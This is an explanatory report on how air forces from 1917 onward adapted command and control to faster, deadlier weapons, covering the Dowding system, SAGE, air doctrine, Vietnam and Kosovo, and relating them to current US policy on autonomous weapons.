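# How air forces adapted command and control to faster, longer-ranged and deadlier weapons, and what carries over to autonomous systems

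## What faster, longer-ranged and deadlier weapons did to command

*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) uses the US joint definition of command and control, in which a properly designated commander exercises authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. Command is the authority and the responsibility that goes with it. Control is how a commander directs and corrects those forces, using information, orders, supervision and recall. A general may have full command of a bomber that has lost its radio but no control over it.

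Where control is weak, commanders fall back on constraint, a limit set in advance on what a force or weapon may attack, where, when or on whose approval. A crew ordered not to bomb beyond a certain river is bound by that limit even without radio contact.

From 1917 onward, aircraft and missiles became faster, longer-ranged and more destructive. As a result, commanders had less time to decide, saw less of what they were striking, and did more damage when they made mistakes. Air forces spent a century developing ways to cope, and these are newly relevant because armed forces are now handing parts of the decision to machines.

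### A century of growth

| Date | System | Speed | Range | Destructive load | Accuracy (CEP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Gotha, German bomber | about 85 mph | about 500 miles | up to 1,100 lb of bombs | no comparable figure |
| 1943 | B-17, US bomber | about 290 mph | about 2,000 miles | about 6,000 lb of bombs | 3,300 ft |
| 1944 | V-2, German ballistic missile | about 3,500 mph | about 200 miles | about 2,200 lb warhead | several miles |
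| Today | B-52H, US bomber | about 650 mph | about 8,800 miles | about 70,000 lb of bombs and missiles | tens of feet or less with guided weapons |
| Today | Minuteman III, US nuclear missile | about 15,000 mph | over 6,000 miles | warhead equal to some 300,000 tons of TNT | several hundred feet (public estimates) |

The speeds, ranges and loads are rounded from commonly published specifications, and no bomber reaches its greatest range with its greatest load. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of a circle, centred on the target, inside which half of all shots fall. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the 3,300-foot figure for American bombing of Germany and the modern figure for guided weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington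 think tank. The 3,300-foot figure covers a campaign of several years without a breakdown by height or weather, so it indicates little more than an order of magnitude.

Even so, the order of magnitude explains a good deal. If misses scatter round the aiming point in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the target is

1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 3,300 feet, a bomb has about one chance in 1,600 of landing within 100 feet of its target. A commander who wanted a 90 per cent chance of at least one such hit needed about 3,600 bombs, or 300 B-17s carrying twelve 500-pound bombs each. This calculation assumes that each bomb misses independently, but real formations released together, so the true figure would differ. CNAS recounts that American commanders massed up to 1,000 bombers over a target and expected harm to the civilians around it. With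 a CEP of 30 feet, a single bomb has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of landing within 100 feet.

This accuracy changed the most likely cause of mistakes. In 1943, a commander could choose the right factory and his bombers would still hit the streets beside it. A guided bomb usually hits the place it is sent to, so the main remaining mistake is sending it to the wrong place. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that Work cites, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused.

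### The time budget

What speed and range did to the commander's clock fits in one line:

time budget = (detection distance − distance at which the defender must meet the attacker) ÷ attacker speed − response time

The division gives the minutes between detecting an attacker and the last moment at which acting is useful. Response time is how long the action takes once someone has ordered it, such as the time for crews to run to their aircraft, fighters to climb or a missile to fly out. The minutes left after subtracting response time are available for working out what is happening and deciding what to do.

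In a hypothetical example, radar detects a bomber 100 miles out, and fighters need 16 minutes to reach the point 20 miles out where they must meet it. At 200 mph, the bomber covers the 80 miles between in 24 minutes, which leaves the commander 8 minutes to decide. At 400 mph, it takes only 12 minutes, so the fighters would arrive 4 minutes late even if the commander decided immediately. Because the fighters' response time stays fixed, doubling the bomber's speed always cuts the decision time by more than half, and in this example none is left once the bomber reaches 300 mph.

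Longer weapon range increases the second distance, which is how far from the target the fighters have to meet the bomber. If the bomber can release a missile 50 miles from its target, the fighters have to meet it at, say, 70 miles instead of 20, and even the slow bomber is only 9 minutes from that line when radar first detects it. Destructive power is not in the formula, but it determines how serious a failure is. A defence that stopped nine bombers in ten would have been a triumph against the Gothas, but letting one in ten through would be catastrophic if the bombers carried nuclear weapons.

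Commanders attacking a target that can move do a similar calculation. They subtract the minutes a strike needs to arrive from the minutes the target will stay in place. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and often drove off before any aircraft could reach them.

The formula overstates the time a defender has to respond, because it assumes that the defender recognises an attack at the first radar contact. That contact may be an airliner, a friendly bomber coming home or nothing, and finding out takes up some of the available time.

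### Who selects the target

When there is too little time for a person to look, think and speak, letting a machine make part of the decision becomes tempting. The standard terms come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon, once launched, attacks a target or specific target group that a person has already selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually selected. CNAS distinguishes the two by whether the target is chosen before or after a person activates the weapon.

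A heat-seeking missile that steers itself for its whole flight is therefore semi-autonomous, provided the pilot chose the aircraft it is chasing. The classification depends largely on the term "specific target group", which under the directive covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, however precisely a sensor can recognise it.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" instead describe what a person does during an attack. A person in the loop must approve each attack, while a person on the loop watches and can stop the system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to the Pentagon's "operator-supervised" autonomous ones. But many fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous even though nobody can call them back, and an autonomous weapon may have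 no supervisor.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so the drone is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of orders could make it an autonomous one without any modification to the aircraft.

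The United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate Congressional Research Service paper (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment in deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate with nobody in the loop. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons when the attack is "time-critical" or large enough to overwhelm the defence.

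These limits may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, and public reporting has so far shown no reissued text.

### Why aircraft became the leading case

Army and naval commanders lost sight of what they directed before air commanders did. By the First World War, most artillery fired from behind cover at targets the gunners could not see. Observers corrected the fire by telephone, and when shells cut the wires, the guns kept to a timetable. On the first day of the Somme, in July 1916, British barrages moved forward on schedule while much of the infantry they were meant to protect lay pinned down far behind. At Jutland, a month earlier, Admiral Jellicoe had to deploy the British battle fleet before he could see the German line, relying on fragmentary reports from his scouting ships.

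But a gun of that period could reach only a few miles of front, which tied it to the troops in that sector, and a fleet at 20 knots took a day to cover the distance a jet covers in an hour. Aircraft at 500 mph can strike a target 1,000 miles away in two hours and another somewhere else that same evening. Because one commander's aircraft can reach targets across a whole theatre of war, every other commander there has a claim on those aircraft. Someone has to choose between the claims, usually from a headquarters out of sight of the targets, and then get the decision to crews who may already be in the air. Air forces faced this combination of distance, speed and competing demands earlier and more severely than other services did.

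Air forces also investigated their disasters in detail, so their history is good evidence of how command arrangements worked and how they failed. It is poor evidence of how often they failed, because inquiries follow accidents and hardly anyone counts the engagements in which the same flaw did no harm. An old weapon's good record also does not show that a new one, with different software and in a different setting, will be reliable. CNAS judges that weapons with autonomous functions have proved effective, reliable and safe over eight decades of American use. The paper gives examples but no tallies of firings and errors, and one of the autonomous weapons it covers, a ship-hunting version of the Tomahawk missile, was never used in combat.

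### Uncertainty, and three responses to it

Commanders lacked information long before faster weapons left them short of time. The military historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) describes command as an endless struggle with uncertainty about the enemy, the ground, the weather and, to a surprising degree, the commander's own forces. (He uses "command" to include control, much as people in business use "management", a usage that Simonetti and Tripodi quote.) Better communications never ended the struggle, because larger and faster forces needed more information. An organisation that knows too little for its task can gather and process more information, or it can reduce how much it needs by splitting the task into parts that subordinates can handle alone. Van Creveld thought the second approach had the better record. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the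 nineteenth century, took that approach when he gave his commanders general directives instead of detailed orders. The practice grew into what armies now call mission command, in which orders state the purpose and leave the method to the subordinate.

Air forces did some of both. Their measures fall into three groups: making the decision faster, making it earlier, and restricting the weapon. This report uses these groups to compare cases, and they are not doctrinal terms. Most real arrangements mixed the three.

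To decide faster, an air force has to detect sooner, move information more quickly and shorten its response. Britain's air defence did this in 1940 with radar and telephones. According to CNAS, suicide attacks on American ships off Okinawa in 1945, and then the threat of atomic bombing, pushed the United States to automate parts of the work. The gains stop where a person has to judge. Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up observing, making sense of what is observed, and acting, but they expect the decision itself to still need a human on the loop. This is their professional opinion, and they offer no measurements to support it. US targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, leans towards more machine autonomy. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine's vision of systems in which "AI initiates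 actions with human monitoring", and its warning that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

In the second response, a commander decides in advance what will count as a target and who may attack it, so that when the time comes a person or machine only has to recognise that the conditions hold. The drawback, as the Somme barrage shows, is that an early decision rests on a forecast and goes on being carried out after the forecast has failed. Just Security gives a modern hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, since the group that a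 person selected no longer exists as a group.

Confining a weapon to an area, a period or a class of target limits what can go wrong. It doesn't give commanders more time, but it reduces the harm if nobody can decide well at the last moment. Department of Defense policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commanders intended, or else break off or ask an operator. Tight limits make a weapon safer but less useful, since the target may be just outside them. The Pentagon declined to field one search weapon that had passed its tests. By CNAS's account, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, and that it increased with the area and duration of the search.

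## Building a picture of the air battle in time to act

To decide faster, commanders need to know sooner where the attackers are. Katharine Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* traces Britain's air defence system back to the German Gotha raids of 1917, when one bomb killed 18 young children at a school in Poplar, east London. Britain already had guns, searchlights and fighters, but sightings came from observers scattered over south-east England, and nobody saw enough of a raid to send the fighters to it.

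In August 1917 Major-General Edward Ashmore took command of the London Air Defence Area. Observers telephoned their sightings to a room at Horse Guards in central London, where staff marked the aircraft with wooden blocks on a large map. Other staff watched the map and told each of 25 regional control rooms about the aircraft in its area. Ashmore's staff, or their successors in the 1920s (accounts differ), also matched the colours of the markers to a clock, so that anyone looking at the map could tell how old a report was.

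Fighters needed the warning most because, according to the website Marconi Radar History, the aircraft of the time could not have climbed to a Zeppelin's height without advance notice from intercepted radio signals and sound locators. The historian David Zimmerman, in *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007), traces the system that won the Battle of Britain to these defences, which predated radar.

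Faster bombers soon made Ashmore's arrangements inadequate. In 1918 he could order fighters up as raiders crossed the coast and still hope to catch them before they reached London. By the early 1930s bombers flew twice as fast, and *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history, explains that the order had to go out while the bombers were still some miles out to sea. Huge concrete "acoustic mirrors", meant to pick up the sound of engines, gave disappointing results in experiments. The alternative was to keep fighters in the air whenever danger threatened, which would soon have worn the squadrons out.

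Even when fighter controllers knew where the bombers were, they had no reliable way to get their fighters to the same place at the same time. In exercises in 1934, the organisers eventually gave the controllers the bombers' locations in advance, and 70 per cent of the bombers still reached London without seeing a fighter.

### Learning to intercept at Biggin Hill

In February 1935 the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins showed that an aircraft could be detected by the radio waves it reflected. By summer their equipment could detect a bomber 60 miles away. Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the government's committee on air defence, estimated that radar would give about 15 minutes' warning. He asked the RAF to find out whether fighters could use that warning.

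The trials began at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, on 5 August 1936. Bombers flew towards the area, and officers in the operations room worked out a course for the fighters and radioed it to them to test whether they would meet the bombers. No radar was available for the trials before late April 1937, so the early trials tested the control of fighters separately from the quality of the warning.

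Controllers began with trigonometry and mechanical calculators. Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, the station commander, lost patience with the machines and directed a perfect interception by eye. Tizard then offered a quick rule, the equal-angles method. The controller drew a line on the map between the fighters and the bombers and measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course. He then sent the fighters off at the same angle from their own end, on the same side of the line. The two courses and the line form an isosceles triangle, so at equal speeds both formations reach the far corner together, each having flown

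d ÷ (2 cos θ)

where d is the distance between them at the start and θ is the angle. If they start 20 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 20 miles. Faster fighters arrive early and can wait. If the bombers turn, the controller draws a new line and measures again.

While the bombers flew straight at an agreed height, 26 of 28 runs ended in an interception. Later the bombers could change course, height and speed, and Campbell reports that the fighters came within three miles of them in 85 per cent of 20 experiments. In other accounts, more than 90 per cent of attempts succeeded when the controllers knew the bombers' height and it stayed the same, but only about 60 per cent did when the bombers changed height or the fighters arrived below them. These results can all be true, because a fighter three miles from a bomber may still be unable to attack it. The equal-angles triangle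 did not account for height, so it could bring fighters to the right spot on the map but several thousand feet too low. They then had to climb while the bombers flew on.

### One raid through the Dowding system

Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding took over the RAF's new Fighter Command in July 1936 and joined radar, observers and fighters into one national network. He explained how it worked in *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946), an official despatch he had written in 1941. *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991) includes a talk in which the historian Derek Wood followed a typical raid through the network. It is usually called the Dowding system, but Campbell objects that this name gives one man credit for the work of many. She has a stake in this because her father, Sholto Douglas, set up the Biggin Hill trials for the Air Ministry and later replaced Dowding.

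Coastal radar stations often detected a raid while it was still forming up over France. The main stations stood about 30 miles apart and had an average range of about 80 miles, but they could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered lower altitudes. Operators telephoned the raid's position and height to the filter room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters outside London.

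Each radar station had its own errors, so two stations tracking one formation would report it in two places. Plotters put both reports on a gridded map, and an officer called a filterer judged which ones belonged together. Judging too early could send fighters after a formation that did not exist, but waiting for another report used up time they needed to climb. Once satisfied, he replaced the reports with a single numbered track, and the whole network used that number from then on. The filter room also had to work out whether the aircraft were friendly, which Dowding considered its hardest and most important task. In September 1939, Spitfires shot down two RAF Hurricanes after a false alarm, in what became known as the Battle of Barking Creek.

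Staff then read the track over direct telephone lines to Dowding's operations room and to the groups and sectors concerned. A group defended a region, and a sector defended part of it from one or more airfields. Each had its own map on the same national grid. Plotters used counters of three colours, changing colour every five minutes, and removed each counter after 15 minutes. A bomber at 250 mph covers about 21 miles in five minutes, so an officer who mistook an old counter for a new one could send fighters to a place the bombers had already left.

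The main radars faced out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, the Observer Corps, with some 30,000 members, tracked it by eye and ear. Observers reported to the Corps's own centres, which passed the tracks to sectors and groups, and the groups passed them up to Dowding.

The group commander decided which sector would meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector commander chose the squadrons. Pilots at "readiness" could take off within five minutes and those at "stand-by" within two. Selected fighters transmitted an automatic radio signal for 15 seconds every minute, and ground stations took bearings on it, so the sector controller had his own aircraft and the enemy's on one map. He steered the fighters with short coded orders such as "Vector 230", which meant to fly a course of 230 degrees. The formation leader took over when he saw the enemy, and the controller resumed control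 once the fighters headed home.

| Level | Information received | Decisions made |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter Command headquarters | All radar reports, and observer tracks sent up by the groups | Whether a formation was hostile, and which group should take a doubtful one |
| Group | Tracks in its region, and the readiness of its squadrons | Which sector should respond, and in what strength |
| Sector | Tracks near its airfields, and bearings on its own fighters | Which squadrons to send, and their course and height |
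| Formation leader | Course, height and news of changes | How to attack once the enemy was in sight |

Each level got only what it needed because the links between the levels were slow. A telephone line carried one conversation at a time. The sector's radio channel also carried the fighters' automatic signals, which took up part of every minute. The filter room might receive 15 radar reports a minute from around the coast, and reading them all to a pilot over Kent would have blocked the channel on which he needed to hear his next course. Even with better radios, he could not have used news of a raid on Yorkshire. In van Creveld's terms, the RAF gathered much more information and reduced how much each person needed.

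The drawback was that everyone's picture depended on the people at the top. In January 1940 an operational research report described the filter room's results as being of "appallingly low standards". On several busy occasions the filter room's staff had to ask radar stations to stop reporting. Critics wanted each group to filter its own reports, but Dowding refused until the Air Staff overruled him in October 1940. A track could also look clean even when the information behind it was poor. By Dowding's account, radar estimates of the number of aircraft in a formation were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent. At night, tracks were too inaccurate to bring a fighter within sight of a bomber unless searchlights lit up the bomber.

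The network also had gaps. Some Army anti-aircraft guns moved so often that Fighter Command didn't know where they were or have them on its telephone system, so nobody could warn their crews that friendly aircraft were nearby. The sector rooms were mostly in brick buildings above ground, and a bomb destroyed the one at Biggin Hill on 31 August 1940. The RAF had prepared for such losses with stand-by rooms in nearby buildings, including a butcher's shop. Wood recalled that after bombs badly damaged the radar station at Poling in Sussex, a mobile set was working nearby within about a day and a half.

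Radar achieved much less without such a network. In December 1939 a German radar detected British bombers an hour from their target near Heligoland, but its operators had no way to contact the fighters. Over 100 German aircraft took off, but fewer than half found the bombers. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, American radar operators detected the Japanese attackers about an hour before they arrived and telephoned a report. The officer who took the call knew that American B-17s were due, assumed the radar had detected them, and did not pass on a warning.

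### How often did interceptions succeed?

Accounts of the battle often say that the share of fighter sorties that met the enemy rose from 30–50 per cent to about 90 per cent. The lower figures describe pre-war practice in some versions and the fighting over France in others. All of them appear to come from a popular account that the Air Ministry published in 1941. Dowding thought highly of that account but complained that it overstated the Hurricane's speed by 30 mph and made the battle sound less close than it was. He himself claimed only that controllers achieved interceptions "in a good percentage of occasions by day".

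An improvement is easy to believe, since fighters on standing patrol relied on luck to meet the enemy. The 90 per cent figure is much less certain. Researchers would need to check it against a count from squadron records, including sorties that chased false tracks, before using it to measure what the control system contributed.

### Two time budgets

Even with radar there was little time to spare. Suppose radar detects a raid 80 miles from its target, a port on the south coast, and the fighters must meet it 10 miles out. Dowding put the speed of the main German bombers at a little over 250 mph, so they cover the 70 miles in about 17 minutes. Grant Matla, in an article for the Warfare History Network, gives the usual fighting height as 10,000 to 15,000 feet. Fighters at readiness need five minutes to take off and, at an assumed average climb of 2,000 feet a minute, another seven and a half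 to reach 15,000 feet.

The time lost in filtering is harder to establish. *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain*, a discussion on an aviation forum, cites unnamed official reports that put the delay at up to four minutes. This is weak evidence, so the table uses four minutes as a pessimistic case. The table also includes a raid at 175 mph, a conservative speed according to the same discussion. The jet column assumes fighters on stand-by that can climb to 40,000 feet in seven minutes.

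| Minutes | 1940 raid at 250 mph | 1940 raid at 175 mph | Jet bomber at 600 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the bomber to fly 70 miles | 16.8 | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| Take-off | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Climb | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Filtering | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Left for deciding | 0.3 | 7.5 | −6.0 |

Bombers approaching at 250 mph would leave the group and sector commanders a total of about 20 seconds to decide. They usually had longer, because loaded bombers flew below their top speed and radar often detected them beyond 80 miles. The defenders had still more time when the target was as far inland as London. Keeping pilots in their cockpits at stand-by saved another three minutes, though they could not stay there all day. With sound locators, which had a range of 20 miles at best, the fighters would have been about 10 minutes late even with no filtering delay.

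If a raid held its course, the controller could allow for the four-minute delay by estimating how far the raid had moved since the last report and aiming fighters ahead of it. The delay did its damage when the raid turned, because the controller kept steering fighters towards a place the bombers were no longer going. The forum discussion therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the delay ruined interceptions because a raid could travel many miles in four minutes and a pilot could see other aircraft only about three miles away.

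Against the jet, the fighters would be six minutes late even if deciding took no time. Longer-ranged radar could make up the time. A bomber at 600 mph flies ten miles a minute, so detecting it at 160 miles would leave two minutes for deciding. But a four-minute-old position report would be 40 miles out of date, and a turn in that time would ruin the interception. A large attack on North America would also have produced more tracks than people could plot by hand. American controllers were still using slide rules, paper charts and grease marks on Plexiglas boards, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*.

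### What SAGE automated

The US Air Force replaced those boards with the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of computers that entered service in 1958. The first computer ran at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey. According to Air & Space Magazine, each machine weighed 250 tons and had 49,000 vacuum tubes. *Semi Automatic Ground Environment*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that SAGE cost more to deploy than the Manhattan Project.

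Radar stations sent digital reports over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer matched each report to an existing track, predicted where the aircraft would be next and displayed the result. Filter room staff had previously done this work. Once an officer assigned a fighter to a target, the computer calculated the intercept course, which controllers at Biggin Hill had worked out by eye, and recalculated it as the target moved.

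Later additions let the centre send course corrections directly to the autopilots of some fighters, so no controller had to read them out. The centre steered BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, in the same way until the missile was close enough to home on the bomber with its own radar. A person had chosen the bomber before launch, so under the Pentagon's current definitions BOMARC would be a semi-autonomous weapon.

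People still decided what each track was and what to do about it. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes the computers as helping operators track, identify and potentially intercept aircraft. An operator selected a track by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at its mark on the screen. If staff could not identify an aircraft from the ground, a fighter went up to look at it. The centres could then order fighter squadrons, BOMARC sites and the Army's shorter-range Nike missile batteries to attack (Federation of American Scientists, *Strategic Air Defense*). Each combat centre supervised several sectors, much as Dowding's groups had.

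Automation saved less time than one might expect from its cost. If SAGE had cut the four minutes of filtering to zero, the fighters in the jet column would still have been two minutes late. Earlier detection had to make up the difference, so the United States and Canada built a line of radar stations across the far north. The computers helped more by keeping many fast-moving tracks up to date at once than by saving time.

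### Jamming, mass attack and missiles

SAGE never faced a real attack. The closest test was Sky Shield, a series of exercises from 1960 to 1963 in which American bombers played the enemy. The first took place in September 1960, with civil airliners grounded and about 2,000 defensive sorties planned. According to the encyclopedia article, the defenders would have intercepted only about a quarter of the bombers. That figure comes from a secondary source and doesn't account for differences in altitude, jamming and the rules of each exercise.

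*Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) finds that the exercises also exposed weaknesses in the high-altitude formation tactics that American bombers had kept from the Second World War. The bomber force responded by sending aircraft in singly at low altitude, which made the defenders' task harder because ground radar cannot detect aircraft far below the horizon.

If the defenders stopped only a quarter of 100 nuclear-armed bombers, 75 would get through. American planners hoped to do better by attacking each bomber with fighters, then BOMARCs, then Nikes, as Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes. If each layer stopped half of the bombers that reached it, only 12 or 13 would get through. But this assumes that the layers fail independently. Fighters and BOMARCs both relied on the direction centre to bring them near the target, so jamming that corrupted its tracks could defeat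 both, though Nike batteries had their own radars.

We know little about how SAGE would have coped with heavy jamming. In *Stories about SAGE*, a former participant recalls annual exercises in the late 1960s in which bombers jammed at full strength, but the exercises were mainly meant to test the Army's missile units. Experienced operators could sometimes pick out an aircraft on a jammed screen, which was one reason to keep people watching the radar.

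By the time SAGE was ready, the main threat was shifting from bombers to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, the year before the first direction centre opened. At 15,000 mph, a missile covers 200 miles in 48 seconds, and no fighter or BOMARC could catch it. Missiles also threatened SAGE itself. According to Air & Space Magazine, SAGE's computers were on Strategic Air Command bases, which Soviet missiles would probably have struck before any bomber arrived. The Air Force kept SAGE running into the early 1980s to watch for aircraft and used separate radars to detect missiles.

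## Dividing authority between headquarters and aircrew

Fighter Command could divide its decisions by region because the bombers came to it, and only the fighters nearest a raid could intercept in time. An air force on the attack cannot divide its decisions so easily, since several ground commanders may want the same squadrons on the same morning. Its crews also run into things that nobody at headquarters foresaw.

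For decades the US Air Force divided authority according to the formula "centralised control, decentralised execution". One air commander sets priorities for the whole force, while units and crews decide how to carry out their tasks. *Centralized Control and Decentralized Execution* (Hinote, 2009) argues that this "master tenet" describes a trade-off, and that airmen had begun to repeat it as a slogan. Hinote wrote it soon after leading strategy planning at the headquarters for the air wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

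### Penny packets

The First World War produced evidence for both sides. Artillery spotting went better when aircrew kept working with the same battery. But at Saint-Mihiel in September 1918, Brigadier General Billy Mitchell controlled about 1,500 aircraft as one force, and Baltrusaitis (2004), in *Centralized Control with Decentralized Execution*, credits that concentration with almost completely keeping German aircraft away from the American troops. Mitchell did not command all the units he controlled, and he complained that he had to overcome objections every time he wanted to concentrate them. Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, however, wrote in 1919 that unified control during a battle was no substitute for training and operating with the army all the time.

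In the winter of 1942–43 the Allies in North Africa divided their aircraft among several organisations with separate chains of command. They struggled to shift aircraft to meet German attacks, and German bombs killed many Allied soldiers. Air Marshal Sir Arthur Tedder, a senior Allied air commander there, later said that air power "in penny packets is worse than useless". The campaign doesn't show how much of the failure came from dividing the aircraft, because the Germans also had hard-surfaced airfields near the front, while rain turned many Allied airstrips to mud.

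A hypothetical example shows what Tedder was worried about. Four army corps share 40 aircraft, ten each. One corps comes under attack and could use 25, while the other three need five each. If every corps keeps its own, 15 aircraft sit idle while the corps under attack is 15 short. A single commander could use all 40. But if all four corps are under attack and could use 20 each, pooling puts no more aircraft in action and only lets the commander choose which corps go short. Pooling also assumes that any corps can request aircraft and have them arrive in time.

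In July 1943 the US Army wrote Tedder's view into FM 100-20, the most centralising of the American field manuals, which required in capital letters that control of air power "must be centralized". The manual never recommended decentralisation, but it did let a commander attach aircraft to ground units that were operating independently or were isolated "by distance or lack of communication".

### A word that changed sides

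After the U.S. Air Force became independent in 1947, its doctrine writers kept changing where they used the word "control". The table follows Hinote's history up to 1975, and its last row comes from *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1, The Air Force*.

| Edition | What stays at the top | What goes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Control | Aircraft for isolated or independent ground units only |
| 1953 | Overall direction | Control |
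| 1971 | Allocation and direction | Control and execution |
| 1975 | Control | Execution |
| 2021 | Command | Control ("distributed") and execution ("decentralized") |

Air Force doctrine favoured delegating control to lower levels in its 1953 and 1971 editions, but from 1975 it favoured keeping control with senior commanders. The 1971 edition strengthened the language on decentralisation because Air Force leaders thought President Lyndon Johnson had meddled in tactical details over Vietnam. The 1975 edition included a phrase that senior commanders could use to justify meddling in such details themselves.

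The phrase also confused the other services. Hinote quotes an Army major, Mark Davis, who called it illogical because control is about execution. Davis has a point, because if control means directing and correcting forces, an air commander who keeps all of it leaves crews little to decide. Airmen usually meant only that the commander chooses which aircraft go where and for what purpose, and the crews choose how to attack. Hinote proposed making this explicit by specifying centralised command and control at the strategic and operational levels of war (the campaign and its purposes) and decentralised execution at the tactical level (the individual fight).

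The Air Force took a different approach in 2021. Under the current wording, one air commander holds command, including responsibility for the whole air effort. That commander can delegate planning and coordination to subordinate headquarters or dispersed locations, which is called distributed control. Strike leaders, air battle managers and forward air controllers then make the decisions on the scene. Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023) calls the change quiet but radical, while Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* presents it as an evolution of the old tenet. The change is radical in at least one respect, because the formula now has a middle level for the first time, where someone other than the air commander can plan and redirect operations. A later reorganisation under General David Allvin, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a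 more lethal, resilient force*, kept the three-part wording.

### Targets chosen in Washington

President Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets for Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, often over lunch on Tuesdays. For much of the campaign, pilots needed Washington's permission to bomb within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi, and they had to stay out of a strip along the Chinese border. China had sent an army into Korea in 1950 when American forces approached its border, and Johnson did not want a stray raid to draw China into the war in Vietnam.

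These limits made a wider war less likely, but they left decisions to people who could not see the target. Cloud might cover an approved bridge for days, and a crew that found a supply convoy nearby might have no authority to attack it.

Inside the theatre, by contrast, control was too divided. The Air Force and Navy split North Vietnam into zones called route packages to avoid coordinating with each other. Airmen still cite this as a case of splitting airpower into "penny packets". The Air Force complaint that Vietnam was "centralized control run amuck" describes only half the problem. Washington made too many decisions about individual targets, while no single air commander in the region could move the whole force.

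Elsewhere in the same war, controllers in airborne command posts sent available aircraft towards new targets and left the attack to forward controllers and strike leaders. Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, cites this as a successful division of authority. The same air force used both approaches at once, depending largely on how much political damage a mistaken strike could do.

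### Kosovo and the cost of consent

By the time NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, commanders could hold daily video conferences across the Atlantic. NATO's 19 governments agreed on broad stages of the campaign, and officials in Washington, London and Paris reviewed many sensitive targets one by one.

Each extra approval required makes it less likely that a proposed target will be cleared for attack. If three governments each accept 90 per cent of proposed targets, and their objections are unrelated, all three will accept about 73 per cent. With 19 governments, the figure would be about 14 per cent. Real objections overlap, so fewer targets would be lost, but this effect may help explain why NATO did not ask every member to approve every target. Each review also takes time, which matters little for a bridge but a great deal for a column of vehicles that can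 move before the review is finished.

Kometer (2007), in *Command in Air War*, finds that target approvals and the decision to send no ground troops drew General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, into the details of air strikes. Politicians would hold Clark responsible for individual bombs, so he had good reason to keep such decisions for himself. This left his subordinates with less authority and less reason to work things out with one another.

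Kometer writes that if avoiding an incident that could split the alliance mattered more than stopping the ethnic cleansing, the US administration was right to approve targets and rule out ground troops. The alliance held together, and Yugoslavia accepted terms after 78 days. Nobody can say whether an air commander with more freedom would have won sooner or split NATO. Approval at the top did not guarantee accuracy, since American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

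### The "tactical general"

In Vietnam, Washington could choose a target but not watch the attack, whereas a general overseeing operations in southern Iraq in the 1990s and early 2000s could do both. Baltrusaitis describes a strike on an Iraqi radar at Nasiriyah after Iraqi forces had fired on aircraft patrolling the no-fly zone. The task force commander first had a U-2 spy plane photograph the site. He wanted more information, so he sent an F-14 with a camera pod, and analysts on an aircraft carrier passed him its picture almost immediately. When the strike aircraft arrived, he told the pilot which heading to attack from and asked for a description over the radio of what the targeting pod showed. He ordered the pilot to release the bomb only after hearing that description.

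The bomb destroyed the radar and did little damage to the neighbourhood, but the pilots were annoyed. They had trained for years to make these judgments and took the general's attention as an insult to their competence. Baltrusaitis reports that this happened many times. Critics call a senior officer who does a junior officer's job through a video screen a "tactical general".

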